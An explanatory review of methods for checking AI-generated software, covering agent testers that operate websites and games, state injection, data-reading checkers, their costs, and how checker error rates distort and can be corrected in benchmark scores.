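UI-TARS and GPT-4.1 made the same number of errors, but mostly of opposite kinds. GPT-4.1 often accepted code that seemed to implement a feature, even though the feature didn't work when somebody tried it. UI-TARS made this mistake less often, but it often rejected working features because it failed to complete tasks that a person could do. Passes from UI-TARS were therefore more reliable than those from GPT-4.1 (82% were right, against 72%), but its rejections were less reliable (69% were right, against 82%).

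The main task in WebDevJudge is to choose the better of two websites. Its 654 pairs come from WebDev Arena, where users request a website, see two versions and vote. These votes were not reliable enough to use as the correct answers. When two experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the users only 53% of the time and with each other 65% of the time.

Li and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each request, averaging about 30 yes-or-no items. Two of the researchers then used both websites and chose the better one, consulting the rubric when the choice was hard. Their choices agreed on 89.7% of a sample of pairs.

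The agent scored each website separately, and the one with the higher score won. Its choice matched the human label for 60.6% of the pairs. GPT-4.1, given the code and a screenshot of the opening page, matched the label for 60.9% of pairs when it scored the sites separately on a five-point scale and 70.3% when it compared them side by side. A person matched it for 84.6%. When GPT-4.1 used the same yes-or-no rubric as the agent, which is the fairest comparison, it matched the label for 65.0%. On this evidence, operating the websites gave no advantage in choosing between them.

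GPT-4.1 did better in side-by-side comparisons when given only the code (69.6%) than when given only the screenshot (60.6%). The screenshot showed only the opening page, so it didn't show what any of the buttons did.

Since the agent and the code judges make different errors, Li and colleagues tried combining them. They counted an interactive requirement as met if either the agent or the language model judged it met. This raised GPT-4.1's agreement from 65.0% to 66.2%, or about eight more pairs out of 654. The rule accepts working features that only one checker wrongly rejects, but it also accepts broken features that either checker wrongly passes. Requiring both to agree would reject broken features that only one checker wrongly passes, but it would also reject working features that either checker wrongly rejects.

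Some errors occur with both methods. One rubric asked for a row where users could rate a "Demonstration", and the website labelled the row "Presentation". People accepted this, but the language model and the agent both rejected it, despite instructions to accept equivalent features.

### Combining an agent with written tests

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent check a website by using it through a browser and by writing short programs that inspect the page. The agent judges only the 326 of the benchmark's 1,526 tasks that ask for a complete website. For the others, which involve editing or repairing an existing site, a language model reads the patch and compares screenshots from before and after.

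The agent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Before the agent opens the site, a language model writes a fixed checklist of actions and expected results. The agent carries out the actions in the browser, saves screenshots and error messages, and then writes a small test for each item. If a test fails, the agent can read the site's code and correct how the test finds a button, but it can't change the expected result of clicking it. This keeps much of the precision of a scripted test without requiring every site to use the same labels. Finally, the agent scores each item and discards any score without saved evidence.

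Lei and colleagues combine the items with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores much more influence than an ordinary average does. If three items are each worth 10 points and a website scores 10, 10 and 1, its ordinary average is 70% but its harmonic mean is 25%. They treat a zero as 1, because a true zero would make the whole score zero. A broken feature therefore lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary rubric, even if the website does well on many easy items.

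Lei and colleagues compared the judges with people on 200 samples. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, scores for complete websites had a correlation of 0.93 with the human scores. The correlation was 0.88 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.76 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so agreement with people depends heavily on the model. A correlation of 0.93 means that the agent and the people largely agree on which sites are better. It doesn't show how often the agent is wrong about a single feature, so it isn't directly comparable with the accuracy figures for AppEvalPilot or UI-TARS.

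Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the ten models the benchmark scored, and it came first overall. It might favour its own work, although people ranked the models in nearly the same order.

### Unit tests first, then play

Peng and colleagues use an agent as an extra stage after ordinary tests. Their benchmark takes functions from 43 existing applications, including games, text editors and media players. The model has to rewrite one missing function, such as a game's main loop, from a description and the surrounding code.

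The program then goes through three stages. It has to run, pass the unit tests and behave correctly when an agent called PlayTester uses it. In a game, PlayTester tries to win. In other applications, it tries to use as many features as possible. *Play@k* is the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes all three stages, and it uses the same formula as pass@k. These are the results for Python with three attempts:

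| Model or system | Runs | Also passes unit tests | Also passes play | Unit-test successes lost in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.6% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 17.5% | 10.2% | 6.9% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 50% |
| DeepCode, an agent system using GPT-5-mini | 17.9% | 14.2% | 6.4% | 55% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the fall from the first stage to the last, which is from 18.6% to 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. About two-thirds of that fall happens at the unit tests, but play, the last stage, still adds a lot. DeepCode beats Claude Sonnet 4 on the unit tests but falls well behind it in play.

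Qwen3-Coder scores 5.9% on unit tests and 6.1% on play, which is impossible if every program has to pass the unit tests first. Small differences in the table are therefore unreliable.

The unit tests can also reject good code. The projects' own tests covered less than half of the lines of code, so Peng and colleagues had a language model write more, based on the original functions. A program that works differently from the original may fail one of these tests and never reach PlayTester.

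Three engineers checked 100 of PlayTester's passes and 100 of its fails. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 16% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Its agreement statistics are consistent with 16 of the 100 fails and 5 of the 100 passes being wrong. At those rates, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out for Claude Sonnet 4, because it passed about three times as often as it failed in play. DeepCode failed more often than it passed, so its true score would be somewhat higher than 6.4%.

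### One failed attempt rules out one path

Hong and colleagues explain why an agent's fail verdicts are harder to trust than its pass verdicts. They describe a program as a graph in which each point is a *state* (everything the program shows and stores at a given moment) and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. A feature works if at least one path of actions leads to a state with the expected result.

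This definition reverses the usual logic of testing. One successful run proves that the feature works, but a failed run rules out only the path the agent took, since the agent may have missed another path that works.

Hong and colleagues list four sources of uncertainty about a failed attempt:

- *Imperfect grounding*: the agent clicks the wrong place or the wrong control.
- *Incomplete observation*: the control it needs is off the screen or inside a closed menu.
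- *Reasoning hallucination*: it misreads the screen or draws the wrong conclusion.
- *Runtime instability*: a slow server or a passing glitch interrupts the attempt.

The DiagEval system starts only after an agent has returned a fail. A language model reads the record of the attempt, picks the most likely source of the problem and chooses a step to restart from. It then plans follow-up attempts, or *probes*, of three types. An *alternative transition* (type A) tries another way to reach the same goal, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click. It suits grounding and reasoning errors. An *observation expansion* (type B) scrolls, opens menus or visits other pages to find what the agent missed. A *reproducibility test* (type C) repeats the action under nearly the same conditions, mainly to see whether the failure was a glitch.

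In one example, the agent has to click the upvote button for a post in a particular subreddit, a forum devoted to one topic. It fails on the site's home page. When it simply retries, it takes almost the same route and fails again. DiagEval attributes the failure to incomplete observation and plans a different route. The agent then finds and clicks the button, and the vote count rises from 1500 to 1501.

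### How DiagEval weighs a failed probe

Each failed probe makes it more likely that the software is at fault. DiagEval keeps a score p for this, starting at 0.5, and updates it after a failure:

new p = p / (p + (1 − p)γ)

Here γ is the assumed chance that the probe fails even though the feature works. Hong and colleagues set it to 0.6 for type A, 0.5 for type B and 0.4 for type C. A failed type C (reproducibility) test therefore counts most heavily against the software.

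The paper's example is a video editor whose upload button doesn't respond. Scrolling to find another way to upload (type B) fails, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.67. Trying the keyboard (type C) fails and raises p to 0.83. Double-clicking with different timing (type A) fails too, raising p to 0.89, and the system attributes the failure to the software. In the main experiments, the process is set to stop once p reaches 0.7.

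The score isn't a true probability, because the researchers chose the values of γ by hand. The formula also assumes that a probe of a broken feature always fails, so it leaves out false passes. If a probe succeeds, DiagEval stops and returns a pass.

DiagEval ran up to three probes in each round. After one round, it had corrected 45.6% of the false fails on WebDevJudge's 502 tasks and 47.0% of those on RealDevBench. After two rounds, the figures were 59.6% and 62.1%.

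Simply retrying corrects fewer false fails than DiagEval does, because an agent that has overlooked a menu once will often overlook it again. Of the 114 false fails on the WebDevJudge tasks, one round of DiagEval corrected 52, while one retry corrected 20. Retries corrected 33 even when a success in any of three attempts counted as a pass.

The probes also helped a different agent, UI-TARS running on Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy on the WebDevJudge tasks rose from 54.8% to 76.9% after two rounds.

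### What the extra attempts do to false passes

DiagEval can change verdicts only from fail to pass, so it can't reduce false passes, and each extra attempt on a broken feature gives the agent another chance to pass it by mistake. The table shows AppEvalPilot with Gemini 3 Flash, alone and with two rounds of DiagEval. The false passes are calculated from the other published figures.

| Test cases | Method | False fails | False passes | Accuracy |
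|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDevJudge (279 working, 223 broken) | Agent alone | 114 | 37 | 69.9% |
| WebDevJudge (279 working, 223 broken) | With DiagEval | 46 | 63 | 78.3% |
| RealDevBench (338 working, 91 broken) | Agent alone | 132 | 18 | 65.0% |
| RealDevBench (338 working, 91 broken) | With DiagEval | 50 | 29 | 81.6% |

On both sets, accuracy increased because DiagEval corrected far more false fails than it added false passes. But the share of broken features that passed rose from 17% to 28% on the WebDevJudge tasks and from 20% to 32% on RealDevBench. A developer who mainly wants to catch bugs may prefer the agent without DiagEval.

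The gain also depends on how much of the software works. On both sets, DiagEval lowered the share of working features that were wrongly failed by about 24 percentage points, but raised the share of broken features that were wrongly passed by about 12. If those changes held elsewhere, DiagEval would reduce accuracy wherever fewer than about a third of the features work, such as in Chi and colleagues' collection of game requirements, of which only 22% worked.

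The RealDevBench result looks less impressive when compared with a checker that passes everything, which would be 78.8% accurate because 338 of the 429 features work. The agent alone was much less accurate than that, and DiagEval judged only 12 more features correctly than the checker would. But DiagEval caught 62 of the 91 broken features, while the checker would catch none.

The WebDevJudge tasks are more evenly divided, and DiagEval scored 78.3% on them, compared with 75.1% for GPT-4.1 reading the code. A stronger model alone was not enough to match this, since AppEvalPilot reached 74.1% and UI-TARS 74.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Later models may do better.

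Counting a feature as working if any path succeeds can also be too generous. In one of Hong and colleagues' cases, a dashboard shows a count of six tasks, but the agent finds only four under "All Tasks". In another attempt, adding up the tasks under each status filter gives six, which confirms the count. But if "All Tasks" really leaves out two tasks, most users would call that a bug. The same problem arises when a keyboard shortcut saves a file but the "Save" button does nothing. The test case has to specify whether the goal is to save the file or to save it with the button.

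### Faults that an agent is likely to miss

Some requirements forbid an outcome, such as an online shop charging a customer twice or a user opening another person's account. An agent can't confirm that such a requirement is met by finding one path that works, because a different path might break the rule. It would have to try every path, and even a small application has too many. Ten independent on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, while AppEvalPilot runs about 15 to 20 test cases per application.

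Faults that depend on timing are hard to trigger and easy to overlook. PlayTester takes its screenshot one second after each action, so it can miss a message that appears only briefly. An agent that checks the screen after every click is also unlikely to press "Pay" twice within a tenth of a second, as an impatient customer might. Slowness can also cause false fails. On a page for designing animations, Hong and colleagues' agent couldn't test the pause button because the animation ended before it could click. DiagEval avoided this by first setting the animation to repeat forever.

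Other faults don't show on the screen. A website that stores passwords as readable text looks the same as one that protects them. A "Delete my account" button may show a confirmation but leave all the data on the server. WebCompass's agent can read the site's code and error messages, so it could find some of these faults, but only if the checklist includes a check for them. To find the rest, a developer needs a security review or tests that inspect the stored data.

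An agent may also fail to reach the later parts of a long program. To check the last level of a game, for example, it first has to win all the earlier ones. GameGen-Verifier avoids this by putting the game directly into the state that needs checking.

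## Placing a program in a chosen state and inspecting the result

An agent that tests a game by playing it has to be good at the game. Suppose the specification says that the final boss changes its attack after losing half its health. To check this, the agent has to clear every earlier level and then survive half the fight. If it dies before then, the attack change remains untested.

*State injection* lets a checker test a later part of a game without playing the earlier levels. A game stores its current situation in variables, such as the player's position, the boss's health and the list of finished quests. A checker that can find these variables can change them while the game is running and start the test in the middle of the boss fight. GameGen-Verifier, which Jia and colleagues introduced in May 2026, checks whole games this way.

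### Conditions before and after

Each check in GameGen-Verifier is modeled on the *Hoare triple*, a notation from logic for what a piece of code achieves. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation, which is now usually written {P} C {Q}. It means that if the precondition P holds before the code C runs, the postcondition Q holds when C finishes.

Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y is at most r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y·q and r < y. For 17 divided by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3, so 17 = 2 + 5·3.

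The equation holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each round subtracts y from r and adds y to y·q, so the equation remains true. The loop ends only when r < y, which gives the other half of the postcondition. However, the triple doesn't guarantee that the program finishes. If y is 0, the subtraction changes nothing and the loop runs forever, but the triple still counts as true.

Jia and colleagues replace the code in the middle with a short series of player actions. A triple for the boss fight could be:

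- *Precondition:* the boss has 52 of its 100 health points and is in its first phase, and the player is within reach, holding a sword that does 5 points of damage.
- *Actions:* the player strikes once.
- *Postcondition:* the boss has 47 points and is in its second phase.

A proof of a Hoare triple covers every state that meets the precondition. GameGen-Verifier checks only one such state, or a few if the rule has a boundary worth testing, such as a strike that leaves the boss with exactly 50 points.

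### How GameGen-Verifier works

1. A language model reads the specification and writes triples for the rules that matter most, such as collisions, scoring and progress between levels. The checker must be able to construct the precondition directly, the actions must be few, and the postcondition must be clear enough for a pass or fail.
2. A model reads the game's source code to find the variables behind each precondition. One game might store the boss's phase in `game.combat.bossPhase`, and another might use a different name.
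3. The system starts a fresh copy of the game and sets the variables. For a boss fight, it adds the boss to the arena, moves the player there, provides the sword and marks the earlier quests as finished.
4. It carries out the actions.
5. A model that can read images compares the screenshots and logs with the postcondition. If the postcondition concerns a stored value, such as the boss's health, a line of code can check it exactly.
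6. The system traces each failure back to the requirement it came from, and also fails any requirement that depends on that one. If the player can't pick up the sword, a requirement about killing the boss with it fails too. Every other requirement passes.

Under the last rule, a requirement passes even if the model never wrote a check for it. A check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the rule, for example because the system couldn't set up the state after several tries.

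### The trial on 100 games

Jia and colleagues built VeriGame, a dataset of specifications for 100 games in seven genres: action, adventure, casual, puzzle, simulation, strategy and board games. They started from popular games on Steam and Apple's App Store and kept those with clear rules and a manageable size, which probably makes them easier to check than games in general. They removed the games' titles so a model couldn't rely on what it remembered of the originals. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, then wrote each game to run in a web browser.

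Three people played every game and marked the requirements it violated, and a majority vote decided each verdict. The researchers compared these verdicts with GameGen-Verifier's and with those of an agent that played the game from the start. Because this agent checked a few easy requirements and then stopped, the researchers also ran a version that had to continue until every requirement had a verdict or it ran out of retries. Each method ran five times per game with each of three underlying agents.

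| Underlying agent | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | Playing, full coverage required | 0.588 | 0.968 | 0.484 | 7,356 s |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | GameGen-Verifier | 0.922 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 443 s |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Playing, full coverage required | 0.576 | 0.935 | 0.475 | 8,245 s |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | GameGen-Verifier | 0.902 | 0.892 | 1.000 | 513 s |
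| Claude Code (Kimi 2.6) | Playing, full coverage required | 0.510 | 0.923 | 0.522 | 9,072 s |
| Claude Code (Kimi 2.6) | GameGen-Verifier | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.962 | 614 s |

False passes lower the precision, and working requirements that don't pass lower the recall.

With Codex, GameGen-Verifier took about 7 minutes, while the playing agent took about two hours. Some of this speed comes from running many checks at once, each on its own copy of the game. In a separate test with Codex, the same kind of checks took 457 seconds under the researchers' scheduler and 1,293 seconds when an ordinary Codex session managed them. Even the slower time is less than a fifth of the playing agent's time.

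### How many faults it missed

GameGen-Verifier's accuracy of 0.922 is less impressive given that about 80.8% of the requirements worked, because a checker that accepted every requirement would have scored about 0.808. The 80.8% can be derived from the verifier's recall and precision. A recall of 1.000 means that it accepted every working requirement, so all its errors, 7.8% of all requirements, were false passes. A precision of 0.912 means that false passes were 8.8% of what it accepted. It therefore accepted about 88.6% of the requirements (7.8 ÷ 0.088), and subtracting the 7.8% that were false passes leaves about 80.8%.

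A checker that accepted everything would have scored about 0.81, because 19.2% of the requirements were broken. GameGen-Verifier passed about four in ten of those broken requirements, or 7.8% of all requirements. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives about half.

For 1,000 requirements, the Codex results work out as follows:

| Method | Working requirements accepted, of 808 | Broken requirements accepted, of 192 |
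|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 808 | 192 |
| Playing, full coverage required | 391 | 13 |
| GameGen-Verifier | 808 | 78 |

These counts are approximate. The playing agent's accuracy implies 588 correct verdicts, and subtracting the 391 correct passes leaves 197 correct fails, but only 192 requirements were broken. The paper defines its scores from counts but doesn't say whether it pools them over all games and runs or averages separate scores, and averaging could explain the mismatch. The playing agent's scores are possible only if at most about 77% of the requirements worked. If 77% did, GameGen-Verifier would have missed about a third of the faults.

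When the playing agent passed a requirement, it was wrong only about 3% of the time, compared with 9% for GameGen-Verifier. Most of its errors were the roughly 399 requirements per 1,000 that it wrongly rejected or left "unverified". The scoring counts an unverified requirement as an error, which also lowers recall if the requirement works. This rule is also why the agent without enforced coverage scored only 0.011.

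Counting missing verdicts as errors is reasonable if a developer needs an answer for every requirement. But GameGen-Verifier never has a missing verdict, because it passes whatever it hasn't shown to be broken. Counting the playing agent's missing verdicts as passes too would raise its accuracy from 0.59 to nearly 0.99 if it had left all 399 requirements unverified, but would change nothing if it had wrongly rejected them all. The published scores don't show which is closer to the truth. The trial therefore shows that state injection is much faster and gives far more usable verdicts, but not that it's better at finding faults.

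The human verdicts have a similar weakness. A requirement passed unless most of the players marked it as broken, so one that failed only in a level nobody reached would have counted as working. If GameGen-Verifier had found such a fault, the trial would have recorded a false fail, but there were practically none with Codex and Opus 4.6. The players may have found every fault. Either way, the trial gives no evidence that injection revealed faults the players missed, although finding hard-to-reach faults is the main reason to use injection.

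### States that no player could reach

Injecting a state can create situations that never occur in normal play. A checker might put the player in the boss's arena without closing the door behind them. If the boss then walks out and gets stuck, the fault lies in the set-up. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, says that injected states must respect the rules that always hold in the game, unless the tester labels the check as a robustness test.

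The opposite error would occur if the boss fight worked but the key to the arena never appeared, so no player could reach the boss. GameGen-Verifier would catch this only if it also had a check for the key. *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent building a game uses the player's controls to confirm that the required states can be reached.

*GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the coding agent instructions for writing each of 47 games. The instructions list the starting situations that the tests will use, and the agent must build a test interface that can load them. Every situation must be reachable through ordinary play, and none may already contain the result under test. For example, a test may load a game just before victory, but the game still has to be won.

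This makes the tests precise, but the interface can break the game. In a driving game written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, loading a situation stopped the game's clock, so the car no longer responded to the controls. The car had driven normally when the agent tested it on a freshly loaded page. The game fails the benchmark because the benchmark requires a working interface, but someone who only wanted to play might never notice the fault.

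Zhang and colleagues also send real mouse and keyboard input. In a restaurant game by GPT-6 Astra, dragging with the mouse did nothing when it should have served customers. The game passed nearly all its other checks. Because of failures like this one, only 26 of GPT-6 Astra's 47 games (55.3%) met every core requirement, even though its games passed an average of 93.2% of the checks run in the browser.

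### Larger programs

GameGen-Verifier needs the source code to find the right variables, so it can't check programs whose source is unavailable. Jia and colleagues also tested it only on browser games, whose variables are fairly easy to change from outside. They haven't tried it on the game engines Godot, Unity and Unreal, which allow similar changes.

*StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tried a related method on ten existing applications, including two Unity games, the office suite LibreOffice and the 3D-modelling program Blender. For each application, an agent reads the source code and prepares a *hook*, an interface for loading states and performing actions. For each test, a model then writes a *checkpoint*, a file that restores the required state.

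These are the results for GPT-6 Astra on 61 tests, each run three times. The ranges cover two different GUI agents.

| Starting point | How the tested action is performed | Correct starting state | Test completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening screen | mouse and keyboard | 18.0–21.3% | 0–3.8% |
| Checkpoint | mouse and keyboard | 46.4–48.1% | 14.2% |
| Checkpoint | through the hook | 48.1% | 30.6% |

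Checkpoints helped a lot, but more than half of them failed to produce the correct starting state. The applications can do what the tests describe, so an incomplete test is the checker's failure, and a developer who took it at face value would get a false fail. Large programs such as Blender (2.8 million lines of code) and LibreOffice (7.2 million) seem to be much harder to set up than the small games in VeriGame.

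Performing the action through the hook doubled the completion rate, but it bypasses the mouse and keyboard, so it would miss a fault like the one in the restaurant game, where the rules worked but dragging didn't.

A working checkpoint can be replayed without a language model. In 1,361 such replays of 112 checkpoints, 98.9% gave the original verdict. Half the replays took less than about 0.4 seconds, so a developer could repeat the tests after every change to the code.

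### Reading the program's data instead of the screen

A checker can also inspect a program's variables and files after a test. Evidence on how well this works comes from *computer-use* tasks, in which an agent operates existing software for a user. In these tasks, the checker judges the agent's work rather than the software, but it can likewise either look at the screen or read the data.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 such tasks for 33 desktop applications. A short program for each application reads the application's databases, saved files or internal interfaces and checks an average of 6.9 items per task. The paper compares these programs, on 120 completed attempts, with an LLM judge that used the same lists of items but read the agent's record and looked at screenshots.

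| Checker | Agreement with people, per item | Agreement with people, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Program reading the application's data | 97.3% | 113 of 120 (94%) |
| LLM judge | 92.2% | 95 of 120 (79%) |

In one example, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but put both words into one. The screenshot looks almost right, but the saved file shows what each cell contains.

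The gap between the checkers is 5 percentage points per item but 15 per task, because a task counts as completed only if every item is correct. If errors were independent, the program would judge all the items in an average task (6.9) correctly 83% of the time (0.973^6.9), and the LLM judge only 57% of the time (0.922^6.9). Both did better than these rates on whole tasks. One reason is that a wrong verdict on one item doesn't matter if the task has already failed on another. Errors may also cluster in the same tasks.

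The comparison favours the programs in two ways. The judge never saw the applications' data, which may explain some of its errors. The researchers also selected tasks that a program could check, leaving out 17 that needed a visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects two boxes.

Repairs to the checking programs raised their agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. In one case, an agent had correctly tagged three pictures in the photo editor darktable, but the checker searched the wrong database for the tags and failed four of the ten items. An LLM judge had accepted all ten, and this disagreement led to the bug being found. A judge can therefore help find faults in a programmed check even when it is less accurate overall.

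A program can hold the correct data and still display the wrong image. Peng and colleagues created 80 faulty screenshots, such as blank or partly covered screens, without changing any of the values that their state checks read. Those checks would have passed all 80, but a model that looked at the images rejected 77. These faults are obvious, and the model might miss subtler ones, such as a character drawn slightly out of place. In StatePortal, a program passes a test only if both its data and its image are correct.

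Checking only the final state can also miss errors along the way, such as a character walking through a wall to reach the right place. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks a game's rules at every *tick*, the small time step in which a game updates itself. Out of 666 deliberately broken programs, a checker that examined only the final state passed 236 (35.4%). A checker that examined every tick, but only in the one example situation that coding agents can see, passed 508 (76.3%). For a method like GameGen-Verifier, which may test a rule from a single starting state, the choice of states could therefore matter even more than how closely it monitors the result.

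## What the checks cost, and how their errors distort scores

Somebody has to build a checker by writing tests, a rubric or a list of actions to try, and running it then takes computing or human time for every program it checks. A benchmark can spread the work of building the checker over hundreds of attempts at each task, while a developer who wants one program checked needs all of that work done for a single verdict.

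### The cost of building a check and the cost of a verdict

Raghavendra and colleagues measured the costs of tests and rubrics on the same tasks. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing tests cost an average of $0.499 per issue, and writing a rubric cost $0.245. Running the tests on one patch then cost $0.001 for a container, an isolated environment in which the project runs. Grading the patch against the rubric with GPT-5 cost $0.003. For 16 patches, tests cost about $0.52 in total and rubrics about $0.29. At these prices, rubrics are cheaper up to about 127 patches per task, but the grading costs are rounded to a tenth of a cent, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 85 to 250.

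Those figures are for projects that already run in a container, as every SWE-bench task does. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) covers the whole process, in which agents turn real sessions of AI-assisted programming into tasks with tests and rubrics. Each finished task used 18.2 million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), including those used on discarded candidates. Writing and adjusting the tests took 58.2% of all tokens, and rebuilding the software environment took only 2.5%.

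People are much slower. The same paper cites more than 40 hours of maintainers' work per task for FrontierCode, a human-written benchmark. *AgentSynth* (2025) calculates 17.1 hours per task for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work for agents, from a reported 3,000 hours for 175 tasks. Auditing adds to that time. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified. An automated auditor would take less of people's time, but the one in *SWE-Universe* (2026), which produces training tasks from real projects, reached only 78.72% accuracy on human-labelled tasks.

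A rubric can also be expensive to apply. The judge that Starace and colleagues built for PaperBench grades each criterion separately, rereading the paper and up to ten of the submission's files each time. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens and costs $66 with o3-mini, or roughly 16 cents per criterion for an average paper with 416 criteria. A more expensive judge model isn't always more accurate. GPT-4o cost $120 per submission and had an F1 score of 0.73, while o3-mini cost $66 and scored 0.83. The most expensive of the three, o1, cost $830 and scored 0.84.

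*MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting faults in teams of agents, estimates that human labels cost $38 per record of an agent's work. That pays for 35 minutes of one annotator's time and four 20-minute checks by others, at $20 an hour.

| Stage | Check | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Raghavendra and colleagues, 2026 | $0.50 per task |
| Build | Rubric written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Raghavendra and colleagues, 2026 | $0.25 per task |
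| Build | Rubric written with a paper's author | Starace and colleagues, 2025 | several weeks per paper |
| Verdict | Tests in a container | Raghavendra and colleagues, 2026 | $0.001 per patch |
| Verdict | Rubric, GPT-5 | Raghavendra and colleagues, 2026 | $0.003 per patch |
| Verdict | Rubric, o3-mini | Starace and colleagues, 2025 | $66 per submission |
| Verdict | Plain LLM judge | Zhuge and colleagues, 2024 | $29.63 and 11 minutes for all of DevAI |
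| Verdict | Agent judge that reads files | Zhuge and colleagues, 2024 | $30.58 and 118 minutes for all of DevAI |
| Verdict | Three human experts | Zhuge and colleagues, 2024 | $1,297.50 and 86.5 hours for all of DevAI |
| Verdict | AppEvalPilot, Claude | Bian and colleagues, 2025 | 0.26, with no unit in the published table |
| Verdict | AppEvalPilot, Gemini 3 Flash | Hong and colleagues, 2026 | $0.07–0.11 per test case |
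| Verdict | AppEvalPilot, Claude Opus 4.6 | Hong and colleagues, 2026 | $0.39–0.40 per test case |
| Verdict | DiagEval, two rounds, Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hong and colleagues, 2026 | $0.15–0.23 per test case |
| Verdict | Human labels | *MAADBench*, 2026 | $38 per agent record |

Costs are mostly comparable within a source but usually not between sources, because a "verdict" may cover one patch, one feature or a whole research project. An application with 15 to 20 test cases would cost about $2 to check with AppEvalPilot and Gemini, and $6 to $8 with Claude Opus 4.6. AppEvalPilot's 2025 figure of 0.26 can be compared only with those of other agents in the same table, such as Browser-Use at 1.13 and WebVoyager with Claude at 0.10. GameGen-Verifier's figure is a time, about seven minutes per game, so it can't be compared with these costs.

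The estimated cost of human review for DevAI depends heavily on its assumptions. Zhuge and colleagues priced the experts at $15 an hour, which is very low for people who can judge AI software, but the 86.5 hours cover all three experts, so a single reviewer would need perhaps a third of the time. Even so, people cost many times as much as the agent judge, so researchers usually estimate a checker's error rates from a small number of human labels.

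### How errors change a score

Let p be the true pass rate, the share of programs that are correct. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs that the checker accepts, and b the false-fail rate, the share of correct programs that it rejects. The checker accepts a share 1 − b of the correct programs and a share a of the wrong ones, so the measured pass rate is

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

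Suppose that a is 5% and b is 20%. If 60% of a model's programs are correct, the checker accepts 48% of the total correctly and 2% wrongly, and the model's score is 50%. A model whose true rate is 80% scores 65%. The 20-point difference between the models has shrunk to 15 points. Rearranging the formula gives the reason:

m = a + p(1 − a − b)

Each extra point of true performance adds only 1 − a − b points to the score, here 0.75.

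| Programs that are correct | Measured pass rate | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 96% |
| 80% | 65% | 98% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% |

This checker overstates the scores of weak models and understates those of strong ones. If it accepts a fraction a of incorrect programs and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, the errors cancel out when the true pass rate p equals a/(a + b), which is 20% here. If the error rates are the same for two models, their scores stay in the right order on average as long as a + b is below 1, but the gap between them shrinks, so random variation can obscure it more easily.

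Statisticians call 1 − a − b *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. On the WebDevJudge tasks, the published counts give a J of about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 reading the code and 0.55 for AppEvalPilot with two rounds of DiagEval. With the AppEvalPilot setup, two website builders whose true scores differ by 20 points would appear to differ by about 11.

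### Correcting the score, and when the correction fails

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

The correction changes a score of 65% to (0.65 − 0.05)/0.75, or 80%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening, where test errors distort the apparent number of sick people in the same way.

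In practice, nobody knows a and b exactly. If a researcher estimates them from 50 correct and 50 wrong hand-labelled programs, the estimate of 20% for b has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Even if m were known perfectly, the corrected rate of 80% would have a margin of about 12 points. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 16 times as many labels. At *MAADBench*'s estimate of $38 per record, the first 100 labels would cost $3,800 and the larger set about $61,000, though a label for a short program should cost much less.

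Labels of correct programs matter more in this example because most of the model's programs are correct, but labels of incorrect programs would matter more for a model that usually fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore proposes a way to divide the labels between the two groups to minimize the margin of error.

A poor checker makes the problem worse, because dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance grows as 1/J², so halving J roughly doubles the margin of error. The formula can also return impossible values, such as −2.7% for a score of 3% when a = 5% and b = 20%.

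The correction can mislead even with plenty of labels if the error rates differ between models. Suppose two models are each correct 70% of the time, but one tends to choose the function names that the tests expect, so its false-fail rate is 10% and the other's is 20%. If the false-pass rate a is 5% for both, they score 64.5% and 57.5%. Correcting both scores with a false-fail rate b of 20% gives 79% and 70%, which widens the false gap from 7 points to about 9.

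Datacurve estimates that SWE-bench Pro has a false-fail rate of 24%. A checker that rejects 24% of a model's correct patches can't give that model a score above 76%, yet the best score is 80.3%. Either the estimate is too high, which is possible with a sample of only 30 tasks, or the checker rejects a smaller share of correct patches from the best model than from the models Datacurve tested.

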